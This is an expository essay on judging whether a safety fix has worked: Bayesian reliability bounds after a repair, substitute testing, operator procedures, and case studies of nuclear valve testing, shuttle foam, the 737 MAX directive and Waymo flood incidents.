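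In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old program fails in fewer than one in a thousand demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new program is about 11%, mostly because the 10% doubt includes the possibility that it always fails. Ten tests without a failure lower this to 0.5%, and a thousand lower it to about 0.1%. More tests cannot lower it further, because the assessor never claimed that the old program was better than that. The limit disappears if the old program might have been perfect, but a version that has already failed cannot have been.

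Littlewood and colleagues also prove that a seemingly cautious method can give too optimistic a result. In this method, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one starts from the old version's reliability record and then adds the new tests.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the pump repair failed, and that a failed repair leaves the pump with its old 30% chance of failing in each flood. After ten clean floods, the chance of a failure in the next one is about 0.2%. If a failed repair instead lowers the pump's failure rate to 10%, the chance after the same ten floods is about 0.8%. The risk is higher even though the pump is better, because ten floods would probably reveal a 30% failure rate but could easily pass without revealing a 10% one.

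*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a system that differs from the old one only in that engineers have removed known defects. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past experience as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao find this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system. In their view, confidence that a fix was an improvement should depend on how often similar fixes have made things worse. This test is practical only for an organisation that has kept records of its failed fixes.

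In these calculations, a moderately long failure-free record for the old version usually reduces the testing that the new one needs, but a very long record increases it. A very long record means the old version must have been extremely reliable, and the calculations use the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, which includes a new version that is much worse. An assessor with good reason to rule that out can add this to the stated beliefs and get a better result. The calculations also assume that the old version never failed, so they fit a precautionary upgrade better than a repair after an accident.

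The method is still developing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure, the kind of target Littlewood and Wright preferred.

### How far a good diagnosis goes

An engineer could fairly object that most of these calculations ignore what the repair crew learned by opening the pump. Suppose they found that a float switch jammed against a bent bracket whenever the water rose quickly. They raised the water and watched the switch jam, then replaced the bracket, raised the water again and watched the switch work. This diagnosis and testing might reasonably make them 99% sure of the repair before any flood came. A quiet year would then add almost nothing, and one flood in which the pump worked would raise their confidence only to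 99.3%.

This is a good reply, and Littlewood and Strigini largely accept it for physical equipment. Engineers can build a part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, or redesign one known weak part and leave the rest alone. These arguments depend on continuity. A beam that holds ten tonnes, for example, will also hold nine. Software usually lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. Even a mechanical repair can fail in a way nobody foresaw, if reinforcing one part shifts the strain to another that can't take it.

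It is harder to tell whether the 99% is justified. De Havilland's engineers were confident enough in their modifications to let the Comet fly again, but they had identified the wrong cause. Each uneventful flight before the next crash would have made them slightly more confident, so a quiet period does not correct that kind of mistake.

A track record is one way to check such confidence. If a team has made n similar repairs and all of them worked, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next will work as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three give 80%, the engineers' figure for the pump. To reach 99%, the team would need 98 sufficiently similar repairs, all successful. The old system's own record is a weak substitute for a record of similar repairs. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends modelling the effect of the change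 directly, which is possible only through expert judgement, and notes that uncertainty about that effect often outweighs everything the old data show.

Even a justified prior, meaning confidence held before the new evidence arrives, reduces the testing needed by less than one might hope. Salako and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must cause fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without a fatal event. If the developers can justify being 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than required, about 75 million miles are enough. That is a quarter of the distance, but still a lot of driving to repeat after every fix.

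Tests contribute almost nothing when they are far shorter than the time to failure they are meant to support. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants to expect a million hours before the next failure but will test for only a thousand. He essentially has to believe in the million hours before he starts. They report that British nuclear guidelines dealt with this by limiting what anyone could assume. However good the engineering argument, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

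## Testing the fix in a substitute for the hazard

The owner of the pump could stage 299 floods in a tank in about ten months, at one flood a day. This is a substitute test, meaning a test under conditions made to resemble the hazardous condition. It avoids the long wait for real floods, but a pump that works in the tank may not work in a real flood.

### From the tank to the flood

Someone first has to work out what makes a flood dangerous to this pump. It could be the silt, the speed at which the water rises, two days of continuous running, or a weak electricity supply because the same storm has damaged the grid. The tank has to reproduce anything that could plausibly make the repair fail, but it can leave out the rest, such as the rain.

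The crew should also set a pass mark before the test, for example that the pump must keep the water below a painted line for 48 hours. Otherwise, it's tempting to pass a pump that stalls twice and restarts. The last step is to explain in writing why success in the tank makes success in the basement likely. This step is easy to neglect because the crew can run the whole test without it.

Four differences commonly spoil the argument:

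- **Severity.** Full-strength tests are expensive and can wreck the equipment, so testers often settle for something milder.
- **Duration.** An hour in the tank won't expose a motor that overheats on its second night.
- **Combined stresses.** Engineers may test silt one day and low voltage the next, while a flood brings both together. A pump with enough power to cope with either may stall on the two at once.
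- **Ageing.** The crew tests the repair when it is new, but the flood may come eight years later.

The earlier pump calculation can show how much these differences matter if it also includes some chance that the tank is unrealistic, in which case even an unfixed pump passes every time.

| Floods survived | Chance that the tank is realistic | Confidence that the pump is cured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in the tank | 50% | 89% |
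| 10 in the tank | 90% | 97.0% |
| 299 in the tank | 90% | 97.6% |
| 10 in the tank | 95% | 98.1% |
| 10 real floods | Not applicable | 99.3% |

Increasing the number of staged floods from ten to 299 adds barely half a percentage point to confidence in the fix, because repeating the test doesn't reduce the chance that the tank is too gentle. Ten floods in a slightly more realistic tank add more. Once the first few runs have succeeded, a tester with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it on making the test more realistic.

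### Valves that worked until the water flowed

US nuclear plants relied for years on too gentle a test for their motor-operated valves. Some of these valves stay open during normal operation and must close against a violent rush of water or steam, called blowdown, if a pipe breaks downstream. The industry's standard test was to open and close the valve and time it, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe.

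That test shows that the motor runs and the valve moves, but it leaves out the flowing water that makes closing difficult. The flow presses the valve's disc against its guides, and the motor has to overcome the friction. A torque switch cuts the motor off when the resistance reaches a set level. If that level is too low, the motor stops while the valve is still partly open.

The NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989), better known as Generic Letter 89-10, told plants that the standard test was not enough. NRC staff had concluded that valves would fail in accidents much more often than earlier estimates suggested. The letter asked each plant to work out the pressure and flow that each safety-related valve might face under "design-basis" conditions, the worst that the plant's licence requires it to handle. It also asked plants to set the switches to match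 and, where practicable, test the valves under those conditions. Plants had five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was longer.

The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory was meanwhile testing valves for the NRC in simulated pipe breaks. It tested two 6-inch gate valves in Alabama in 1988, then three 6-inch and three 10-inch valves in Germany in 1989. The engineers chose motors and switch settings that they expected to close every valve, whatever the usual calculations predicted, but one valve still failed to close completely.

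The NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-40* (1990) lists 18 blowdown tests and compares the force needed to close each valve with the force predicted by the industry's standard equation, which uses an assumed friction factor. With a factor of 0.3, the equation underestimated the force in all 18 tests. With a more cautious factor of 0.5, it still underestimated the force in ten.

A bigger friction factor was not an easy correction, because the valves did not behave consistently. Four of them suffered internal damage during blowdown that could raise the force needed to close them. These four had worked normally in gentler flow, so a plant could not reliably measure the force at low flow and scale it up. It also could not test only the last part of the movement, because in some blowdown tests the damage began before the valve was half closed.

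These results limit Littlewood and Strigini's argument from continuity, which uses results under a severe load to predict results under a milder one. Testers who run a mild test have to predict in the opposite direction, and their prediction fails if a new kind of damage starts at a severity between that of the test and that of the accident.

In October 1990 the NRC (1990) gave plants with boiling-water reactors an earlier deadline for the kinds of valve in the tests. They had to correct any deficiencies within 18 months or by the end of the next refuelling outage, whichever was later. In the meantime, the agency asked them to consider raising torque switch settings where the equipment could take it, and to train staff to respond to a break in a pipe with a deficient valve. The NRC had warned in 1989, however, that a higher setting can put more force on the valve's parts whenever it closes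 with little or no flow.

### Closing the file on valves that nobody could test

Working plants could not practicably test some valves in place at full pressure and flow. The 1989 letter also did not recommend that plants simulate a break in the pipe containing the valve, although their analysis had to allow for one. Tests inside the plant would therefore nearly always be milder than the most dangerous accident.

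The NRC suggested a two-stage approach for these valves. The plant would set the switches using the best data available, then obtain test results from similar valves or a prototype as soon as possible. By 1994 several plants were finishing, and the agency had to decide what would count as finished. Gwynn (1994), in *Guidance of Closure of Staff Review of Generic Letter 89-10 Programs*, sent a Texas utility the agency's list of possible grounds for closure. Each of them leaves something to argue:

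| Evidence for a valve | What the plant still has to argue |
|---|---|
| Test at the full pressure difference | The flow in the test resembles the flow in the accident |
| Test at part of the pressure, scaled up | The force rises predictably all the way |
| No-flow test, plus flow tests on similar valves | The valves really are similar |
| No-flow test, plus tests on a prototype | The installed valve behaves like the prototype |
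| No-flow test, plus industry data | The data cover this design and these conditions |
| No-flow test, plus a large calculated margin | The error in the calculation is smaller than the margin |
| Other grounds, such as a risk assessment | The remaining doubt is acceptable for this valve |

This list was useful mainly because it made plants state what they were relying on. The NRC expected a plant to have the status of every valve available, including the basis for closing it out, so an inspector could challenge a particular claim of similarity or margin.

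The claim that valves were similar was hard to support. The NRC's *Information on Schedule and Grouping, and Staff Responses to Additional Public Questions* (1994) advised plants that grouped their valves to test about 30% of each group, and at least two valves, at or near design-basis conditions. For a group of ten, that means testing three. If the plant picks them at random, it will miss a single bad valve 70% of the time, and if two are bad, it will miss both 47% of the time.

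The NRC's other conditions improve those odds. Plants were to give priority to valves with the least spare capacity and the greatest importance to safety, run at least a no-flow diagnostic test on every valve, and consider whether any failure applied to the rest of the group. But the NRC's *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996) reported that some valves had needed significantly less force in flow tests than apparently identical ones. A good result from one valve could therefore be misleading about another.

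The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, tried to reduce the guesswork by running its own tests and building a method to predict the force a valve needs. The NRC approved the method, with conditions, in March 1996. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-48* (1996), several gate valves in the institute's blowdown tests suffered internal damage and behaved unpredictably, while nearly all of the plants' own flow tests used pumped flow. Pumped-flow results may not be enough to show that a gate valve would work in a blowdown, even when they are carefully scaled up.

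The same notice describes a problem with the motor units, known as actuators. Their manufacturer, Limitorque, had a formula for how much turning force they would deliver, and NRC inspectors found that the formula's values came mainly from engineering judgement. People trusted it mainly because the actuators had no significant history of failure, but most of that history would not have included an accident. Preliminary results from the Idaho laboratory's tests of some actuators suggested that efficiency could fall below the assumed value under high load. Low voltage could also weaken some motors more than expected. In an accident, a valve might face high load and low voltage together.

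Ageing was the hardest difference to remove. The friction in a gate valve can rise with use before levelling off, and an old actuator may deliver less force, so a test on a new or little-used valve may overstate how well it will work later. In 1996 the NRC asked plants to keep verifying the valves periodically. It did not require realistic flow tests, partly because blowdown tests had damaged some valves. One approach it accepted was a no-flow test about every five years to measure the actuator's force, with an extra margin for deterioration. The NRC later counted 98 reactor units committed to a joint industry programme for this work.

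The agency closed its reviews of the original programmes once a plant had verified its valves and set up these later checks. That seems defensible, because the plants had found more problems than the NRC expected in 1989, so the tests could clearly expose bad valves. However, Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspections completed in 2022 found plants without a valid test or analysis to show that certain valves would shut tightly against flow. Inspectors judged many of the problems from that round minor because the valves had spare capacity.

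### Foam on the shuttle's fuel tank

Finding a substitute for the hazard was harder for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the leading edge of the left wing. The foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge near one of the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter, which carried the crew.

After this ramp shed foam in June 1992, NASA changed how workers sprayed the area and thought it had fixed the problem. The problem seemed to have gone until the ramp shed foam again in October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last. The record was also incomplete, because on about 30% of all shuttle missions, darkness or the camera angle made it impossible to tell whether the ramp had lost foam.

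This time NASA removed the bipod ramps and installed electric heaters to keep ice off the fittings underneath. It also redesigned the foam around a joint lower on the tank and added a heater to a fuel line where ice formed. Engineers checked the new bipod fitting for ice, checked its structure in simulated flight conditions and tested its foam in wind tunnels.

Engineers had less evidence about the foam already on the tanks. According to the Return to Flight Task Group, the panel that assessed NASA's response to the accident investigation, they chose to "verify by similarity". They had cut up foam from another tank, ET-94, and used what they found to judge the foam on the tanks due to fly. NASA recorded the limitations of its verification in a separate document.

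NASA left one large piece of foam, the protuberance air load (PAL) ramp, mostly unchanged. This long wedge shielded cables and pipes on the outside of the tank from the airflow. PAL ramps had lost foam on two early missions. NASA then changed the configuration and repair rules, saw no further losses, and considered this flight history satisfactory. On the hydrogen tank's 38-foot ramp, workers removed and resprayed only the first ten feet, because they needed to reach the joint below.

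On 27 June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group judged that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations that investigators wanted completed before the next flight. The three were to stop the tank from shedding debris, toughen the orbiter against impacts, and develop ways to inspect and repair its heat shield in orbit. The group found that engineers had met the debris limits set for the tank, but that those limits were too loose. Later work showed that the orbiter could not withstand all the debris those limits allowed.

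Setting a pass mark in advance is not enough if the mark is only weakly related to the harm. The tank's engineers met a definite target, but the tank could still shed debris that might critically damage the orbiter. Some members of the Return to Flight Task Group disagreed with the verdict on the tank because they thought NASA had met the intent of the recommendation, within the limitations it had documented. The group also cautioned that the unmet recommendations did not mean the shuttle was unsafe.

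NASA formally accepted the remaining risk, and Discovery launched on 26 July. A piece about three feet long broke off the PAL ramp 127 seconds after liftoff and missed Discovery. The piece weighed about one pound, roughly 26 times the certified limit of 0.039 pounds for that location, according to NASA's *STS-114 External Tank Tiger Team Report* (2005).

### What the foam tests left out

NASA's tests and analysis had underestimated more than this one piece. Its review team counted 16 significant foam losses on the flight. Most of the pieces were small, and all except the one from the PAL ramp were within their certified limits, but 14 were heavier than the maximum that engineers had predicted.

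To estimate what foam might come off the tank, engineers had sprayed foam onto flat aluminium panels in a simple pattern, without the tank's complicated shapes. They had modelled one type of foam failure, in which air trapped in a void expands as the outside pressure drops and blows out a chunk. Engineers already knew of others, including cracking, crushing and peeling off the metal.

The data also covered only the first 135 seconds of flight, because foam lost later was unlikely to do serious harm. That limit was reasonable for predicting damage but poor for testing whether the foam stayed on. At least three of the losses came after 135 seconds. The limit does not explain the failure of the PAL ramp, which happened within the tested period.

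Flight history was weaker evidence for the ramp than it appeared, because Discovery's tank was the first to fly with PAL ramps made of BX-265 foam. All earlier ramps had used BX-250. The tank had also gone through an unusual amount of rework, and the review team found that foam tended to come off where workers had been most active. Freshly sprayed laboratory panels have not been exposed to months of nearby work.

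Another tank offered a more realistic test. Workers had filled it with supercold fuel twice at Kennedy Space Center before NASA replaced it with the tank that flew. CBS News' *Shuttle Foam Problems Remain* reports that, after Discovery's flight, engineers found nine small cracks in the replaced tank's hydrogen PAL ramp. The finding suggests that NASA could have learned something by fuelling a tank, draining it and examining the foam that it couldn't learn from flat panels, though it doesn't prove that similar cracks caused the foam loss on Discovery.

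NASA argued in its defence that no test on the ground could have settled the matter. Before the launch, it had said that it could fully verify some of its materials and processes only in the combined environments of space, and that it would get the data from the first two flights. This defence has considerable merit, because during launch the foam is chilled from below by the fuel, heated from outside by the air and exposed to falling pressure, all within a few minutes. If NASA had insisted on a perfect substitute for these conditions, it might never have flown again.

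But an agency that uses a flight as a test has not finished verifying the fix, and the Task Group was right to leave the recommendations unmet. NASA could also have learned more before the flight. In a statement carried by SpaceRef, some of the group's members argued that NASA should have clearly understood the physics of foam loss before committing to an early launch date. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, largely conceded that NASA had lacked this understanding. In *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005), he said NASA's mistake was to think it "understood the mechanism for foam loss".

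A fix that removes a hazard can be easier to verify than one that makes it less likely. For the next flight, NASA removed the PAL ramps, so engineers no longer needed to predict when a hand-sprayed wedge of foam would break. They only needed to know whether the cables and pipes would stay steady in the airflow without it, which they could study on scale models in several wind tunnels and on a full-scale model of that part of the tank. According to NASA's *Return to Flight External Tank, ET-119*, tests on actual flight hardware showed no sign of instability.

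NASA was less strict about the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam over the brackets that hold the pipes and cables. Three of them had shed foam on Discovery's flight, and engineers had found cracks in others. In April 2006 managers decided to fly them unchanged, partly because of how they had performed on earlier flights. They argued that a redesign without thorough testing might add uncertainty instead of reducing risk, and planned to watch the ramps with new cameras. Their argument against a hurried redesign is good, but their appeal to earlier flights is harder to accept so soon after the same reasoning had failed for the PAL ramp.

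### Could a bad fix have passed?

Before closing a fix based on a substitute test, its owner should ask whether a bad fix would also have passed. If the crew at the pump site still has the old parts, it can check this by running the unrepaired pump in the tank. An unrepaired pump would very rarely survive ten realistic floods, so if it gets through all ten, the tank is almost certainly too gentle. If it fails in the same way as in the original flood, the crew has good reason to trust the tank when the repaired pump passes. The engineers who watched a float switch jam before they replaced the bent bracket had made the same check.

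The standard valve test could not have met this requirement, because valves that would fail in an accident could pass the test. The blowdown tests could meet it, because they made bad valves fail while engineers watched. Despite extensive tests, neither NASA nor the accident investigators had established for certain why Columbia's foam ramp broke off, so nobody could confirm that a laboratory foam panel would fail for the same reason.

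A test that catches the old fault may still miss one that the fix introduced. Discovery also lost a piece of foam beside one of the new bipod fittings, 148 seconds after launch. The fittings had heaters, which were part of the fix after the Columbia accident. NASA concluded that gas had probably seeped under the foam, possibly along the wiring for the heaters or their temperature sensors, then condensed in the cold and expanded again as the tank warmed. To catch such a fault, testers have to consider how anything the fix added could fail, as well as repeating the conditions of the last accident.

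Spare capacity can make up for some of what a test leaves out. A pump that only just keeps up with the water in the tank could fall behind with a little extra silt, but one that clears the tank at twice the expected inflow can lose some capacity and still keep up. However, the margin has to exceed the likely error, and the blowdown tests showed that engineers can badly misjudge that error when a new kind of damage occurs. Testing at least one spare pump until it breaks is worthwhile because it shows how the pump fails and how far its breaking point is from the flood it has to survive.

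Some differences between the test and a real flood are unavoidable. A tank can reproduce silt, low voltage and two days of running, but it can't easily reproduce eight years of rust. The owner can still reasonably close the repair if he notes that gap in the closing record and sets a date to test the pump again. If the test left out something that could stop the pump in the next flood, such as silt, he should keep the hired standby pump until he has tested for it.

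## When the fix is a procedure for operators

The hired standby pump protects the site only if somebody starts it. The owner can write a procedure for this in an afternoon: when the main pump stalls, the night guard connects the standby pump and switches it on. Because nobody has to design or install anything, organisations often issue a procedure soon after an accident, as an interim measure while engineers work on something better.

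A procedure is also one of the hardest fixes to prove. It works only if the guard notices the stall, recognises what to do, and finishes before the water reaches the switchboard. Even if he succeeds at each step 95% of the time, he saves the switchboard in only about 86% of stalls.

### Time available and time needed

Suppose the water reaches the switchboard 40 minutes after the main pump stalls, so the time available is 40 minutes. The time needed also starts when the pump stalls, so it includes the minutes before the guard knows that anything is wrong. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

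| Stage | Drill on a dry afternoon | Flood at night |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Recognise the problem and find the procedure | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reach the standby pump | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Connect it and start it | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |

Based on the drill, the guard should have 20 minutes to spare, but in the flood he is five minutes late. Most of the extra time passes before he touches the pump. In the drill he was waiting for the alarm and already knew which procedure to use, so the drill tested little except how quickly he could operate the pump.

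Average times can mislead too. If five guards take 22, 26, 28, 31 and 43 minutes, the average of 30 is comfortably within the time available, but the guard who takes 43 is too late. The owner should compare the time available with the slowest time he can reasonably expect. He will learn more about that from one unannounced drill at night than from several on dry afternoons.

### How nuclear plants justify relying on people

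Nuclear regulators have long dealt with this problem, because a plant's safety analysis may rely on an operator to do something a machine could do. The industry calls this taking credit for the action. In 1997 the NRC issued Information Notice 97-78 on plants that wanted to credit operators in place of automatic equipment, or to change the response times they assumed. It describes what the agency's reviewers consider, including the exact steps, the conditions along the operator's route, his training, and the instruments he relies on to know when to act. They also consider whether he could recover from a mistake and how long that would take. A similar review of the guard's procedure would allow for the minutes he loses if he connects the hose to the wrong outlet.

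ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard, sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and carry out the response. If the plant can't safely wait that long, the response should be automatic. These minimums are useful because people who want to credit an operator action have a reason to be optimistic about how quickly someone can do it. But they can't show that a particular crew will recognise a particular event, so plants also need trials.

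After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, when a tsunami cut off power to reactors in Japan, US plants bought portable pumps and generators for staff to connect by hand. The industry's guide to this equipment, NEI 12-06, includes a graded method of validation. Plants identify the actions that have a time limit, then check that the available staff can complete them in time. The check is most rigorous for actions needed in the first hours after the accident and lighter for those needed much later. This is a sensible use of limited effort, since a crew that is an hour slow on the third day can probably catch up. However, walking through the steps in daylight doesn't reproduce the difficulty of working among earthquake debris, so the plant has to use judgement to allow for the difference.

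Airline pilots may have seconds where a nuclear operator has minutes, so an optimistic assumption about their response is more dangerous.

### The 737 MAX directive

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual.

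The fault involved software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down when the actual angle was normal. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later.

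The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes flight 610. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and survived. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore find a response that worked, but the crew on the next flight did not.

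The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) gave airlines three days to put this response in the manual. If the stabilizer moved nose-down without a command and certain other signs appeared, pilots were to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure, set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) estimated the cost at one hour of work, or $85, per aircraft, and $3,825 in total for the 45 affected aircraft on the US register.

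The agency described the directive as an interim action but set no date for a permanent fix, saying only that it "might consider further rulemaking" if someone later identified a final action. The directive was based on Boeing's analysis of the fault and mentions no trial of the procedure with airline crews.

Such a trial might have exposed three weaknesses. The directive listed nine possible signs of a faulty sensor, and a crew might see some or all of them. Several also point to other problems. A shaking control column, for example, warns of a stall, and disagreement between the airspeed displays suggests a fault in the airspeed system. The crew that survived had worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes as well as the one for a runaway stabilizer.

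The most direct of the nine signs was an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The directive listed this alert with the words "if the option is installed". According to Business Jet Traveler, a congressional committee found that the alert did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, although it was certified as a standard feature.

The order of the steps mattered too. According to a note at the end, pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before they cut off the motor. Once the motor was off, they would have to turn a wheel instead. A pilot who hurried to the cutout switches could therefore follow the main instruction and still be left with a nose-down aircraft and a heavy control column.

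### The risk estimate

The FAA was still learning how MCAS worked when it issued the directive. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about the system in early January 2019, two months after the directive.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left the design unchanged. Members of Congress made the estimate public at a hearing a year later. According to Peter DeFazio, the congressman who chaired the hearing, the calculation assumed that 99 in 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

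An estimate like this is no more reliable than its assumption about the crews. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports criticism of the FAA's method for using subjective judgements in place of data. To be 95% confident from trials alone that no more than one crew in 100 would fail, the agency would have had to watch about 300 crews in a row succeed.

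A much smaller trial could still have caught a poor procedure. If each crew had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of 20 in a row succeeding would be less than 0.1%. Simulators were scarce, and the House Transportation Committee cites a count of 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide as late as January 2020. But testing 20 crews would have required just one for a few days, provided it reproduced the fault faithfully.

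### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the NTSB's account of the preliminary investigation, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after lift-off, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The captain's control column began to shake, his airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's, and a general caution alert came on.

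When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed the movement. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and he fully reversed the new movement but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and appear from the flight data to have used them.

The directive called for this step, which stopped MCAS. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, which means the motor was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft dived.

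The crew recognised the problem and took the main action, using the switches, but the aircraft was then in a condition that made the next step very hard. The procedure would still pass a test that checked only whether the crew used the switches. A better trial would have continued until the aircraft was flying steadily and the pilots no longer had to struggle with the column.

It would be unfair to conclude that competent pilots would have coped where these pilots failed. The NTSB's report dealt with the gap between how Boeing and the FAA had assumed crews would react and how these crews did react. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

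### What the simulator tests left out

While designing the aircraft, Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS movement with pilots in a simulator. The engineers made the stabilizer move at the rate and for as long as MCAS would command. The pilots felt the column grow heavier, watched the trim wheel turn and saw the nose drop.

The engineers didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this movement in practice, so the pilots in the tests didn't have to deal with a shaking control column or with airspeed and altitude alerts. This is the same mistake as testing the pump with silt one day and low voltage the next, except that here the combination affected the pilots' attention. The NTSB judged that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response.

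Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions, which it used across its aircraft, were consistent with FAA guidance. On that basis it classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so the design had to meet less demanding requirements.

Business Jet Traveler reports that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS in a simulator. A single MCAS movement lasts up to ten seconds, so a pilot who took that long would face the full effect of the first movement before responding. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA or its customers, and was not required to.

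Practice could have made the pilots' response faster, but Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid simulator training. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737. The FAA staff who set training requirements learned only after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it much more control over the aircraft.

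### Before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reports that, during the debate over grounding, agency engineers suggested there was a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The estimate had not gone through management review because detailed flight data were lacking, so officials did not act on it. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* gives a more favourable account, in which the FAA waited to obtain and interpret better data and did not override an internal recommendation. Even on that account, the agency relied on a procedure to keep the aircraft flying while it worked out whether that procedure had failed in the second crash.

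The permanent fix relied less on the pilots. Boeing submitted new software that used both flight control computers at once, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records multiple tests of it under failure conditions. The FAA's proposed rule also required new display software, changes to the stabilizer trim wiring, work on the angle-of-attack sensor system, and revised crew procedures. The final rule replaced the 2018 directive. The FAA says the review of the automated flight control system took 20 months.

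The fix still relied partly on pilots, and the evidence about them was less satisfactory. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If people who want a fast reaction help run the test, a fast time may show only that the pilots knew what was coming. In January 2020, Boeing changed its position on training and recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots.

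In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools to check assumptions about pilots' responses, then write those tools into its rules. A later government review, reported by AVweb, still listed a shortage of measured data on human performance among the things the FAA needed to fix.

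### Robotaxis in floodwater

Waymo's cars have no drivers, so the company itself has to follow any operating procedure for them. The procedure determines when and where Waymo sends its cars and when it takes them off the road.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. The car had detected the water in time, but its software responded too weakly.

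Waymo restricted its operations the same day, changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its safety board decided to conduct a recall. Waymo owns all 3,791 affected cars and reported that every one had received the interim measure on 20 April. Most recalls take months or years to reach that many vehicles, so the result was excellent as an implementation check.

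Waymo also acknowledged in its recall report that the restrictions were an interim remedy and that it was still developing the final one. In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report, but set no date. That was still a firmer commitment than the FAA had made in 2018, because the record showed that Waymo still owed the regulator a final remedy.

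The restrictions worked by keeping cars away from floods. The recall report describes no change to what a car would do if it reached one. The restrictions could therefore work only if a person or an automatic rule flagged a likely flood before the car arrived.

### The storm in Atlanta

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio accident, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's account that an empty robotaxi encountered a flooded road, stopped and became stuck. This happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's own triggers took effect.

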